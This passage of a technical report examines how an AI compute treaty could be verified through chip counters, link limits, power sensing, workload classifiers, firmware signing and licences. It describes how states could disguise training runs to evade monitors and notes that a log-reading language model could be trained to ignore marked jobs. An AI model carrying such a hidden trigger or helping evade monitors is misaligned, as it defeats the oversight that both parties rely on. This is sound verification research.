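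The other remedy is a delay. The auditor only has to confirm that a hash of the data existed a certain time earlier, without reading the data, and a public blockchain could do this instead. With a limit of 10²⁶ and a delay of three months, ten runs could still add up to 10²⁷, but the nine waits between them would take 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits, for a total of 30 months.) The delay slows cheating but doesn't prevent it, and honest developers would have to wait three months to use new data.

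The interlock could hold incoming data in a buffer for a few seconds, which might be enough delay to hinder clusters that work in parallel. Five seconds of data at 1 gigabyte a second is nearly 40,000 times what Earl Grey's main memory can hold, so the buffer would probably have to be encrypted storage outside the trusted base.

Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an explanation, as long as the log kept a total. With an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month, importing the weights of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than a century. But that allowance would be far too small for chips that serve users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 such chips needs about 1.4 megabytes of traffic a second, which adds up to the size of those weights in 11 days. The treaty might therefore need to separate chips that serve users from those that train models.

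### Chip numbers and hours

Checking some treaty rules requires none of this equipment. According to Baker and colleagues, checking a limit on how many chips a state owns would require only the state's declarations and good evidence that it has no hidden clusters.

Limiting the number of chips also limits the number of operations if the chips stay in small, separate groups. Sixteen H100s running constantly at their 16-bit peak would do about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, so reaching 10²⁶ would take 200 years. With 8-bit numbers, it would take 100 years.

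A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days at peak speed. Scher and Thiergart would add up the compute used by the declared workloads that inspectors have verified and compare the total with what the chips could have done. At 40% of peak, the cluster performs about 10²⁶ operations a month. If the declared workloads accounted for 95% of that, the remaining 5% could add up to a forbidden 10²⁶-operation run within 20 months.

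The verifier also has to guess how efficiently the prover uses its chips. If it assumed 50% of peak and an honest company managed only 20%, more than half of the expected work would seem to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a company use its chips better, though this would mean giving technology to a rival.

### Facility power

A few ordinary electricity meters can measure the power use of a whole data centre, but precise readings for individual chips may require an extra part between each chip and its power supply. The total for the site is enough to confirm that a data centre has shut down, if inspectors also look for hidden cables and generators.

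Measuring power is much less useful for finding a small violation than a large one. Nvidia's B200 chips use up to 1,200 watts each, so 100,000 of them use up to 120 megawatts, and a 1% error equals the consumption of 1,000 chips. The measured total also includes cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, which the verifier would have to estimate and subtract. The verifier also cannot tell from power use whether the work went into one model or ten.

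### Limits on links between groups of chips

A treaty could also limit how much data leaves each group of chips. When many copies of a model train together, they must constantly exchange gradients, but copies that serve users don't need to communicate with one another. A low limit can therefore block large training runs without affecting most other work.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images sent up to 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second separated training from the other two tasks.

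They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers work alone and exchange results only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still large enough to set off the alarm. If the limit had instead slowed traffic to 1 megabyte a second, sending 100 gigabytes would have taken about 28 hours, which is inconvenient but possible. Larger models would face much longer delays, since a single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take more than 15 days at that rate.

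The same limit would slow the loading of a finished model just as much, so the treaty would need an exception. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models through a server that the verifier trusts. They also warn that a limit may not stop training that changes only a few weights, or reinforcement learning, in which a model spends most of its time generating answers to learn from. A limit also cannot stop a training run that fits inside one group.

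Their monitor is software on the prover's own machines, and they admit it is trivial to falsify. A treaty would need a hardware limiter on the connection of each group of chips, plus seals or cameras to expose extra cables. With 72 chips per group, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 limiters instead of 100,000 interlocks. A limiter only has to count bytes.

| Treaty rule | Chip numbers and hours | Facility power | Link limits | Interlock on every chip |
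|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on the chips a state owns | Yes, if it has no hidden chips | No | No | Unnecessary |
| A temporary shutdown of a data centre | Yes, with a meter on each server | Yes | No | Unnecessary |
| A ban on large training runs | Only if the chips are in small, separate groups | No | Yes, for training that needs heavy traffic | Yes |
| A monthly limit on a site's operations | Only as an upper bound | Rough estimate | No | Unnecessary if each chip has a secure meter |
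| A limit on the operations behind one model in a large cluster | Only if the whole cluster could not exceed it | No | No | Yes, with sound local counts and checks on outside data |

Petrie and colleagues would exempt small clusters from other rules if the chips in those clusters could communicate only slowly with the outside. The two states could then allow large training runs in a few declared data centres and install interlocks only there.

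## Classifying workloads

If a treaty allows large training runs only in a few declared data centres, the verifier has to know that chips elsewhere are not training. Counting operations is not enough to tell training from inference (running a finished model), because both consist largely of the same multiplications. Distinguishing them requires workload classification, which probably adds more to a module's trusted base than any other proposed function.

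### What the module would have to recognise

A treaty could ask whether a job is training or inference, whether it uses a permitted model, and whether it serves a permitted purpose.

In inference, data pass through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct each weight, and an update, which writes the corrections to memory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it once. This difference may become less useful for classifying workloads, however. Reinforcement learning already consists largely of inference, and Ansari warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable as models gain more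 from computation during inference.

Checking for a permitted model takes less judgement. A module can hash the weights as they enter the chip and compare the hash with a list. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the check works with a list of permitted models but not with a list of forbidden ones.

A job's purpose is the hardest thing to check about it. For example, whether a chemistry question is legitimate depends on what the text means, which a power meter cannot measure.

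Classifying workloads enlarges the trusted base because it has three requirements that a fixed circuit for counting operations does not. The module needs detailed data about the work, which the prover most wants to keep secret, and enough computing power to interpret those data. It must also be revised often, because developers keep changing how they train models and cheaters keep finding new ways to disguise their workloads.

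### Thresholds on power and traffic

The simplest classifier compares one measurement with a limit, which takes perhaps a few hundred gate equivalents. Rahman and Tajdari tested this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. They ran 286 configurations of non-training programs on an Nvidia H100, and 35% of the configurations fell within the range typical of training. Scher and Thiergart rate a threshold on the number of chips in a job as unlikely to work between states, because a state can split a large job into small, innocent-looking ones.

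Measuring a chip's power use does little to rule out hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case it was 116% of the chip's capacity, which can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the verifier re-execute the declared work.

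The rhythm of power use is more informative. When thousands of chips train together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tracked this drifting rhythm with a method also used in sonar. The method needs one meter for the whole site, taking at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

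The most effective disguise tested hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model, so a one-month run would take almost two months. These results are encouraging for such a cheap sensor, but the power data came from a simulation. The method would also flag other workloads with a similar rhythm.

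Patterns in network traffic can also identify training jobs. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that Huawei's cloud researchers helped build to diagnose slow training jobs. From one minute of records showing which machines exchanged data, when and how much, the system identified every training job and how each divided its work among chips. But the platform it monitored was for training, so it did not have to distinguish training from inference, and the platform's users had no reason to hide anything.

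A meter on the building or a monitor on its network switches can supply all these data, so a treaty that relied only on thresholds and rhythms would not need a classifier inside the module.

### Classifiers trained on examples

Rahman and Tajdari trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Its inputs were nine counters that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power use, temperature, memory use and clock speed, read once a second. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The classifier was also at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work run on GPU models missing from its training data.

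The prover's software reads these counters, so it could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume a protected path for reading the counters, signed messages to the verifier, and secure boot for the monitoring software. The trusted base would include all of these and the classifier. Their forest has 400 trees. If each tree had 1,000 branching points of 8 bytes each, the forest would take up roughly 3 megabytes, about 25 times the main memory of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip.

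With a sensor outside the chip, a verifier does not have to trust the counters. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because the chip then waits mainly for memory and its current briefly dips.

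*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a third source of data. The verifier places a block of data in the chip's memory and, at random times, has the chip compute a hash from it. The verifier then checks the answer and how long it took. The method uses the chip's own circuits but not its counters.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a GPU was running its declared work, instead of whether it was training. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 during permitted work and trained a model to flag anything that looked different. The model needed no examples of training workloads or of attempts to disguise them.

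| Experiment | Data | Result without new disguises | Detection of training under new disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 43–100%, depending on the disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |
| Kimpson | Current, 23.4 hours | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
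| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows in the worst case |

The experiments used different disguises, so the last column cannot be used to rank the methods. Kimpson did not test the disguise that was hardest for the other classifiers to detect, which mixes small updates to a few weights into ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of that disguise to at least 98% with an extra rule, but they wrote the rule after the disguise had succeeded. In their tests, disguises slowed training by 28–69%, which might be too expensive for a company but not for a state with spare chips.

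False alarms are a serious problem at the scale of a treaty. One alarm in 8.8 hours on a single GPU would mean about 11,000 an hour on 100,000 GPUs. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from one alarm, but even a rate 100 times lower would mean more than 100 investigations an hour. The verifier would therefore have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

Classifiers may also fail on unfamiliar workloads. Kimpson used his own recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled all of the permitted prompt processing as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

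His own method fails if the recordings of permitted work used to calibrate it are wrong. When he added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the method no longer detected the best-hidden run. It still recognised ordinary training and raised no extra alarms, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. Inspectors would have to watch the chip while they made the recordings, and return whenever the prover wanted to declare a new kind of work.

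### Recomputing samples of a declared graph

Petrie and Aarne describe a method that relies less on statistical patterns. The developer declares a compute graph, which lists every operation in a job and the data passed between operations. The guarantee processor checks that the graph follows the rules and that the chip does what the graph describes.

If a developer declares the whole graph in advance, the module can reject a forbidden job before it starts. This suits a model that always performs the same operations. In many recent models, however, the data determine which parts of the model process them, so nobody can list the exact operations beforehand. The developer can instead declare each operation as it happens, but then the module can detect a forbidden job only after part of it has run.

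To check the declarations, the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results. If the AI chip multiplies two square matrices with 8,192 rows each, the whole product takes about 1.1 trillion operations, but checking one number in it requires only one row, one column and about 16,000 operations. As with the partial authentication of network traffic, a small sample would probably miss a single false result but would expose a prover who falsified many.

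A different check covers the whole matrix with less computation. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that one can test whether *A* × *B* = *C* by picking a random vector *r* and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For matrices of this size, that takes about 2,700 times fewer operations than the multiplication. The processor would still have to read all three matrices, about 400 megabytes with 16-bit numbers, and allow for rounding errors. The module would also need a random number source so that the prover cannot predict *r*.

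*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a similar division of labour to prove that a model was trained with certain privacy protections. A protected area of an ordinary processor holds the model and the random numbers, and it also updates the weights. An untrusted GPU does the heavy calculations, and the protected area recomputes some of them. This keeps the GPU's calculations out of the trusted base, but the protected area must hold the whole state of the model.

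Petrie and Aarne aim to recheck one of a Blackwell chip's 192 small processors, which gives a rough idea of how large the guarantee processor would be. Blackwell is a family of chips, though, and Alpay and Alpay measured 148 small processors on a B200, the data centre version. Nvidia says the B200 has 208 billion transistors.

| Circuit | Transistors |
|---|---|
| Ibex, smallest version | About 67,000 |
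| OpenTitan, research version | About 22 million |
| 1/192 of a B200 | About 1.1 billion |
| 1/148 of a B200 | About 1.4 billion |

The last two figures are rough because they include a portion of the chip's shared memory and connections. Even so, the guarantee processor would be about 50 to 60 times as large as a complete small security chip, and correspondingly harder to inspect. If power tests miss trojans four orders of magnitude smaller than the design, as Becker and colleagues suggest, an entire extra Ibex processor could go unnoticed inside the guarantee processor.

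The graph is also too large for a module. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs ten kernels (programs that the chip applies to a block of data) a second, and that each takes 1 kilobyte to describe. With 100,000 chips, the graph grows by 1 gigabyte a second, or 86 terabytes a day. One chip's part would fill Earl Grey's main memory in 13 seconds. The modules would have to divide the analysis among themselves or summarise the graph, and a suitable summary depends on the rule. Operation counts are easy to summarise, but determining whether a workload is reinforcement learning may require much more of the graph.

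Petrie and Aarne also consider letting developers use the chip only through approved software that cannot express forbidden jobs. This would make the checks simpler, but the approved software would become part of the trusted base. Adapting an existing tool such as PyTorch would save work but risk bringing in flaws, since its designers did not write it to resist a hostile user.

### A language model that reads the logs

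The most ambitious method is to have a language model check the kernel logs and usage statistics for signs of a disguised job. Petrie and Aarne suggest running it locally so the prover can be confident that its secrets stay on site. Such a model could detect that a declared purpose does not fit the code, which a power classifier cannot do. It might also answer questions about how people use a model, if the module gave it access to their requests.

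A fairly small language model has 8 billion weights, which take up 8 gigabytes at one byte each. That is about 60,000 times Earl Grey's main memory. If four bytes of log make one token, the unit of text that a model processes, each chip produces about 2,500 tokens a second. Reading all of them with this model would take about 40 trillion operations a second, or 2% of an H100's peak. The module could instead read just a sample of the log, but it would then miss more.

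The classification model could run on the AI chip it monitors, which has plenty of memory and computing power. The trusted base would then include that chip, which the verifier has good reason to distrust. Petrie and Aarne's alternative is separate secure hardware, which would effectively be a second AI chip.

Inspectors can read the source code of a fixed rule, but they cannot work out from a model's 8 billion weights how it will respond to every log. Whoever trained the model could have taught it to ignore jobs that carry a certain mark. The prover also writes much of the model's input and could word it to cause misclassification. Both states would therefore have to trust the model's training as well as the hardware that runs it.

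### Secret and published classifiers

Rahman and Tajdari measured how much a cheater gains from knowing the classifier. They played both sides for five rounds, inventing disguises and then retraining the classifier on them. In each round, some disguises worked at first but failed after retraining. In the last round, the cheating side could examine the existing classifier, and its best disguise escaped detection 94% of the time. Retraining defeated the disguises used in it, but the new classifier detected only 43–87% of AI training workloads hidden by related disguises that had not been used.

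A published classifier is therefore weak against a state that has time to study it. If the classifier is secret, however, the prover cannot check what it does. It might be written to hide stolen data in its reports or to produce false accusations against the prover. Petrie and Aarne also doubt that the classifier could be kept secret from a state, and some agreements depend on both parties being able to examine the equipment.

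Enforcement makes it even harder to keep the classifier secret. If a module blocks forbidden work, the prover learns immediately which jobs pass. It can keep changing a forbidden job until the module allows it, without reading the classifier. A module that only records data doesn't give the prover this feedback.

In response, Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the records and checking them again later with a better classifier. A prover who fools the current classifier could still be caught by a later one. This strongly deters a state that wants to stay in the treaty and avoid exposure, but it does little to deter one that plans to leave before anyone rechecks the records. Later detection also cannot undo the training.

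The records must also contain enough detail for the later classifier. The amount of storage for 100,000 chips varies enormously:

| Record | Storage per year |
|---|---|
| Nine counters once a second, at 4 bytes each | About 0.1 petabytes |
| Compute graph, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate | About 32 petabytes |
| Current at Kimpson's sampling rate | About 1,300 petabytes |

The prover could easily keep the counters for years. It might keep the current readings for only a few days, or keep only summaries of them, either of which would limit what a new method could find.

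Rereading also allows a compromise on secrecy that doesn't require the classifier to be in the module. The verifier could run a secret classifier on its own equipment and give the prover a commitment to it. After replacing the classifier, the verifier would reveal the old version, and the prover could run it on the same records to check past accusations. Until then, the prover's only protection would be a limit on what the equipment could send out, such as one yes-or-no answer a day.

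An accused prover may be innocent but unwilling to reveal its work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could create a different, harmless job that triggers the same false alarm. This would show that the classifier makes mistakes, but not that the original alarm was false.

### What is lost outside the device

The module only has to take the measurements at the chip. If it records and hashes them, other equipment can interpret them later, and the forest, graph checker or language model can stay outside the trusted base. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose divide the work this way. The analysis is still difficult. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to confirm, from the data exchanged between chips, that a cluster ran only the declared work.

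Moving the interpretation outside the module reduces privacy. A classifier inside the module can examine code and weights and release only its conclusion. If the classifier runs outside, the parties need a separate facility that both trust with the data, or they have to rely on less revealing measurements. Even a current trace can be sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure of models from physical signals. Their own classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one sample in 256, so a filter could remove much of the unnecessary detail before a recording left the site.

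Most importantly, the module can no longer stop a forbidden run as it starts. Kimpson's monitor typically raised an alarm three seconds after hidden training began, and a module with an interlock could then have cut off the chip's data. If the records go to an outside classifier once a day, the run continues until somebody reads the result and acts on it.

How much the delay from outside classification matters depends on how long the violation takes. If a forbidden training run takes a month, a day's delay lets the prover complete only about 3% of it. The other state would still have time to protest, although it could not halt the chips itself. Adapting a finished model to a forbidden purpose may take only a few hours, and a single forbidden request takes seconds. An outside classifier would detect these too late to prevent them, but could still provide evidence that they happened.

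## Updating the rules and enforcing them on the device

A module needs control over the chip to stop a forbidden job within seconds, and it needs new rules as training methods and ways of disguising forbidden jobs change. Updates and enforcement are easy to leave off a list of functions because they don't measure anything, but they change what the parties have to trust. Updates make the module programmable, so an inspection only shows what it did before the latest update. Enforcement lets whoever controls the module stop the owner's chips.

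### How a module accepts an update

Suppose five parties hold signing keys, and the module accepts new firmware if any three of them have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for such a check, called *k*-of-*n*, where *k* is the number of signatures required and *n* the number of parties. With rollback protection added, it works like this:

1. The module copies the new firmware into its own memory and hashes it.
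2. It looks up each signer in a list of public keys, and skips anyone who is not on the list or whom it has already counted.
3. It checks the signature against the hash and, if it is valid, counts the signer.
4. If the count reaches *k*, the module goes on to the last step. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the firmware.
5. It rejects the firmware if the version number is lower than a minimum in protected memory.

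Skipping repeated signers stops one party from submitting its own signature three times. The version check stops the prover from reinstalling an old version that has a known flaw but still carries valid signatures.

| Step | What it adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|
| Hash the firmware | Memory to hold the firmware during the check |
| Recognise the signers | Protected storage for the public keys and *k* |
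| Check the signatures | A circuit or program that verifies signatures |
| Refuse older versions | A monotonic counter |
| Run the new firmware | A processor and rewritable memory |

According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a compact circuit for the signature scheme ECDSA needs about 9,000 gates, roughly half as many as the smallest Ibex processor. The processor and its memory are probably a larger addition than the signature circuit.

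Someone also has to raise the minimum version, because a single flawed release remains usable indefinitely on any chip whose minimum is still low enough to allow it (Petrie, 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*). Petrie proposes that owners raise the minimum when they install an update and prove by attestation that they did.

### Why the signers are part of the trusted base

An update can replace the code that counts operations, signs reports or checks the next update. Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change the list of signers. Three of the five key holders could therefore install firmware that reports false totals and then remove the other two from the list.

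The trusted base thus includes the signers, the devices that store their keys, and the people who write the firmware. Petrie warns that an employee of the chip's manufacturer could add a backdoor before the company signs. A state can reduce this risk by reading the source code, building the firmware itself, and checking whether it gets the same hash.

Suppose the United States and an ally hold two of the five keys, China and an ally hold two, a neutral state holds the fifth, and three signatures are enough.

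The American bloc and the neutral state could force an update on China's bloc. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state. Even if China's bloc refused to sign, its modules would accept the update.

The same arrangement could also block a repair. Suppose Chinese engineers secretly find a flaw that lets their chips bypass the rules, and American engineers discover it months later and write a repair. China's bloc refuses to sign, so the repair passes only if the neutral state signs. If China persuades that state to abstain, the repair has only two signatures and the flaw stays in every module.

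Changing *k* cannot solve both problems. A bloc with *s* keys can prevent a forced update only if the other *n* − *s* parties cannot reach *k* signatures, which requires *s* ≥ *n* − *k* + 1. But a bloc with that many keys can also block any repair. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

| Signatures required | Who can force an update | Who can block a repair |
|---|---|---|
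| 2 of 5 | Either bloc alone | Any four key holders |
| 3 of 5 | Either bloc with the neutral state | Either bloc with the neutral state |
| 4 of 5 | Nobody without a signer from each bloc | Either bloc alone |
| 5 of 5 | Nobody without all five | Any one key holder |

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. They also suggest different thresholds for different changes. For example, three signatures might be enough to adjust a compute limit within an agreed range, while new code would need four. This would make routine changes easier, but repairs usually need new code, so most would still need four signatures.

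### Licences that expire

A prover can also choose not to install an update. This matters little if the module only reports, because its attestation identifies the firmware version and the verifier can reject reports from old versions. But a module that enforces rules needs a way to make the prover install updates.

Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what reaches the device and can block a shutdown command. The chip therefore has to stop working unless it keeps receiving permission in the form of signed licences. Each licence can also specify the oldest firmware version allowed.

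In Petrie's design, a licence contains a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for that chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

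The chip has to protect its identity, the highest licence number used, the remaining allowance and the minimum firmware version. A licence that expires on a date also needs a trusted clock. If the prover could reset the stored licence number to an earlier value, it could use one licence forever. Microscopic fuses prevent this because nobody can reset them, but Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would allow one licence every 18 days for five years.

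Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update about every three months. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, wants the rules to be changeable perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. His design could receive new rules through a one-way link, so the module could not leak data through it.

Expiry also gives the signers leverage. If every update needed unanimous approval and expired after three months, one state could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign the next update. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from these controls would have a strong reason to refuse. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the current version.

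If too few signatures are needed for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old version, and keep using it in some data centres. Attestation would expose the old version on chips that respond, but the state could claim that the other chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, to prevent conflicting approvals. The signing devices would then need inspection too.

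### When a false alarm stops a chip

Avellar and Grunewald recommend investigating a suspected violation and taking enforcement action only if the investigation confirms it. A module that stops the chip as soon as it detects something suspicious deprives the owner of a working chip before anyone has investigated.

At the false alarm rate of Kimpson's classifier, a training run on 10,000 chips would lose a chip about every three seconds if each alarm stopped its chip. Chips in a training run regularly wait for one another's results, so one stopped chip can hold up the rest.

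Honest owners could also lose the use of their chips through failures outside the chips themselves. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that the chips would never work again if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, and that an attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. The paper recommends keeping backups in several places, putting the keys under joint control, and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure does not stop the chips immediately.

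Power cuts are another problem for this design, which puts thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. With 1,000 blocks per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 100 million new licences after a power cut.

Nvidia has objected to kill switches even for exported chips, calling one "a permanent flaw beyond user control" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch, but according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, it would have officials assess whether to add one or a way to reduce a chip's performance.

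Milder enforcement would reduce the harm from mistakes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a cap, which a regulator could lower, on how many other chips each chip can communicate with. A false alarm might then interrupt a large training run but leave the chips available for smaller jobs.

### Enclosures that show tampering and enclosures that respond to it

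Petrie and Aarne think existing seals and cameras would be fairly simple to adapt for a tamper-evident enclosure, which only leaves a trace of tampering for inspectors to find. Even an imperfect enclosure can deter cheating, since a prover would have to open thousands of them without leaving a visible trace on any.

Enforcement needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which must disable the chip before an attacker can disconnect the module. One type has a fine conductor running through its walls and measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if somebody cuts it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature.

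Petrie and Aarne list three ways to destroy the chip. Capacitors could apply a damaging voltage to it, a pulse could permanently change thousands of tiny connections inside it, or a layer of reactive material could burn it. The sensors, their battery and the trigger all join the trusted base, so both states have to rely on them. The verifier needs the trigger to fire during an attack, while the prover needs to know it will never fire otherwise. If it misfired on 0.1% of chips a year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 working ones each year.

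A cheaper option derives the module's secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure. Damaging the enclosure changes the key, so the module can no longer sign valid reports. This needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The damage would disable the AI chip as well only if the key also unlocked something the chip needs, such as its firmware. One leaked copy of the unlocked firmware could then let every chip of the same type run without the key.

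Cooling makes strong enclosures harder to build, because they must let each chip's heat out without leaving an opening for tools. Petrie and Aarne know of only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for security modules. They think states could probably break into even the best current enclosures.

### Fixed or programmable logic

Petrie and colleagues want a programmable module because nobody knows yet which AI systems will be dangerous or which rules will be useful. A treaty might begin by limiting computation and later require safety tests instead. They also want to be able to fix flaws, which a complicated module will almost certainly contain.

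Inspectors can examine a fixed-logic design once and compare samples with it for as long as the modules are in use, and no majority of signers can later turn a counter into a surveillance device. But fixed logic does not protect the owner from a shutdown if it requires licences. The security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* have their public keys wired in at the factory, and whoever holds the private keys can still stop the chips by withholding licences. Only a fixed circuit that accepts no outside commands, such as a counter or a permanent limit on link speed, avoids this problem.

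Petrie and Aarne suggest a possible compromise in FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rearranged by loading a configuration file. Their regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot, and experts could publicly check the file. However, anyone who can approve a new file has the same power as someone who can approve new firmware.

Some parts of a programmable module could also be permanent. Petrie and colleagues describe a baseline ruleset, a limited mode that a chip falls back to when its licence expires. It might always allow small clusters to work, so that no government could shut them down completely. But nobody could reliably repair a loophole in the baseline, because users could refuse the update and keep using the loophole.

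### A flaw found after deployment

Suppose that two years after installation, engineers discover that 100,000 modules do not count operations in a rare number format.

If the modules are programmable, the signers can approve a repair and require it in the next licence. With three-month licences, some chips could keep running the flawed version for up to three months. During that time, anyone could compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A state that delayed installation would have an advantage over those that updated promptly. If the flaw were in the signature check, an attacker might already have installed firmware that would falsely report accepting the repair.

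If the modules cannot be updated, nobody can repair a flaw in them. The parties can still work around the flaw if the modules only report. For instance, the verifier could add an allowance for the most operations that the counter might have missed. If this allowance were too large to be useful, the parties would have to replace the modules. Ten teams working eight hours a day would need 208 days to replace about 100,000 plug-in cards at ten minutes each. Modules on the AI chip's die would stay in use until the chips were replaced.

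A fixed circuit that also controlled the chip would be much worse, because the parties could not close a loophole that let chips run without a licence or correct an error that stopped legitimate work.

Programmable logic therefore recovers better from flaws if the signers can agree, while fixed logic is safer if they might abuse or block updates. For counting, hashing and signing, fixed logic seems the better choice, because the circuit can be small enough to prove correct and the rules can stay outside it. If the states lowered a limit from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, a module that had to enforce the limit would need an update, but one that only counted operations would not.

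### What a treaty loses if the module only reports

If a module only reports violations, other states learn about a violation after it has begun, and sometimes after it has finished. They must then decide whether to protest, impose sanctions or abandon their own limits. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider, the last resort is to cut the power to a whole data centre. Cutting the power needs no switch in the chip, but a foreign government cannot do it without access to the site.

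If the module only reports, stolen and missing chips would also keep working, and other states would have to search for them. Aarne and Petrie note that licences could help if a state claimed to have lost some chips, because the signers could refuse to renew those chips' licences.

On-device enforcement is also much less ready. Ansari finds that most of the highly feasible mechanisms monitor chips or support administrative enforcement, while hardware off-switches are still being researched.

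Aarne and Petrie argue that a treaty based on reports might nevertheless be more stable. In their model, two rivals value keeping the treaty at 1, and winning an AI race at *W*. Losing the race and a catastrophe both count as 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first state to break the treaty wins if there is no catastrophe, breaking it does not pay as long as

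*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 10%, the treaty is stable if *p* is below 74%. With *W* = 2, *p* must be below 56%. These values are guesses, but the model shows why a quick response matters. Under a treaty based on reports, a state that detects a violation can immediately use its own chips without limits, which keeps *p* close to 50%. If modules enforced the rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass them could get ahead while its rival's chips were still locked.

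The same freedom to respond could also make the treaty's collapse more dangerous, since both states would have many unrestricted chips ready for work it had banned. Enforcement would be more valuable if a violation could do decisive harm within hours, before the other state could react. Aarne and Petrie did not consider that scenario particularly plausible in April 2025.

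## Simple sensors inside, analysis outside

A module that only reports violations doesn't have to recognise them itself. In Cankaya's design, network taps hash a data centre's traffic, and a closed facility in the same building later examines a small random sample of it. He wants operators to be able to add the system to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts they can already buy.

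### One request from tap to verdict

Suppose a treaty permits only listed AI models, and somebody sends a question to a chatbot in a Chinese data centre. The question reaches a group of a few hundred chips over a tapped link, and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap cannot distinguish the question or the answer from the file transfers, maintenance commands and other users' traffic on the link.

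1. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small blocks into which networks divide data. It sends out only the hashes, without timestamps.
2. Washington and Beijing both receive the hashes. Beijing recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The data centre's operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each run of hashes contains.
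4. Weeks later, Washington picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into the facility over a one-way link.
5. The operator supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with the model and settings needed to repeat the work.
6. Processors belonging to each party check the traffic against the hashes, reconstruct the question and answer, and run the model again.
7. Screening software checks that the model is on the list and that the treaty allows this use of it.
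8. The processors compare verdicts. If they agree that nothing is wrong, the facility releases only the hashes that Washington asked about.

An operator who cannot produce data that match a hash fails the check outright. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the operator may have lied about the model, or the equipment may be faulty. If the processors disagree, nothing leaves the facility and the parties investigate.

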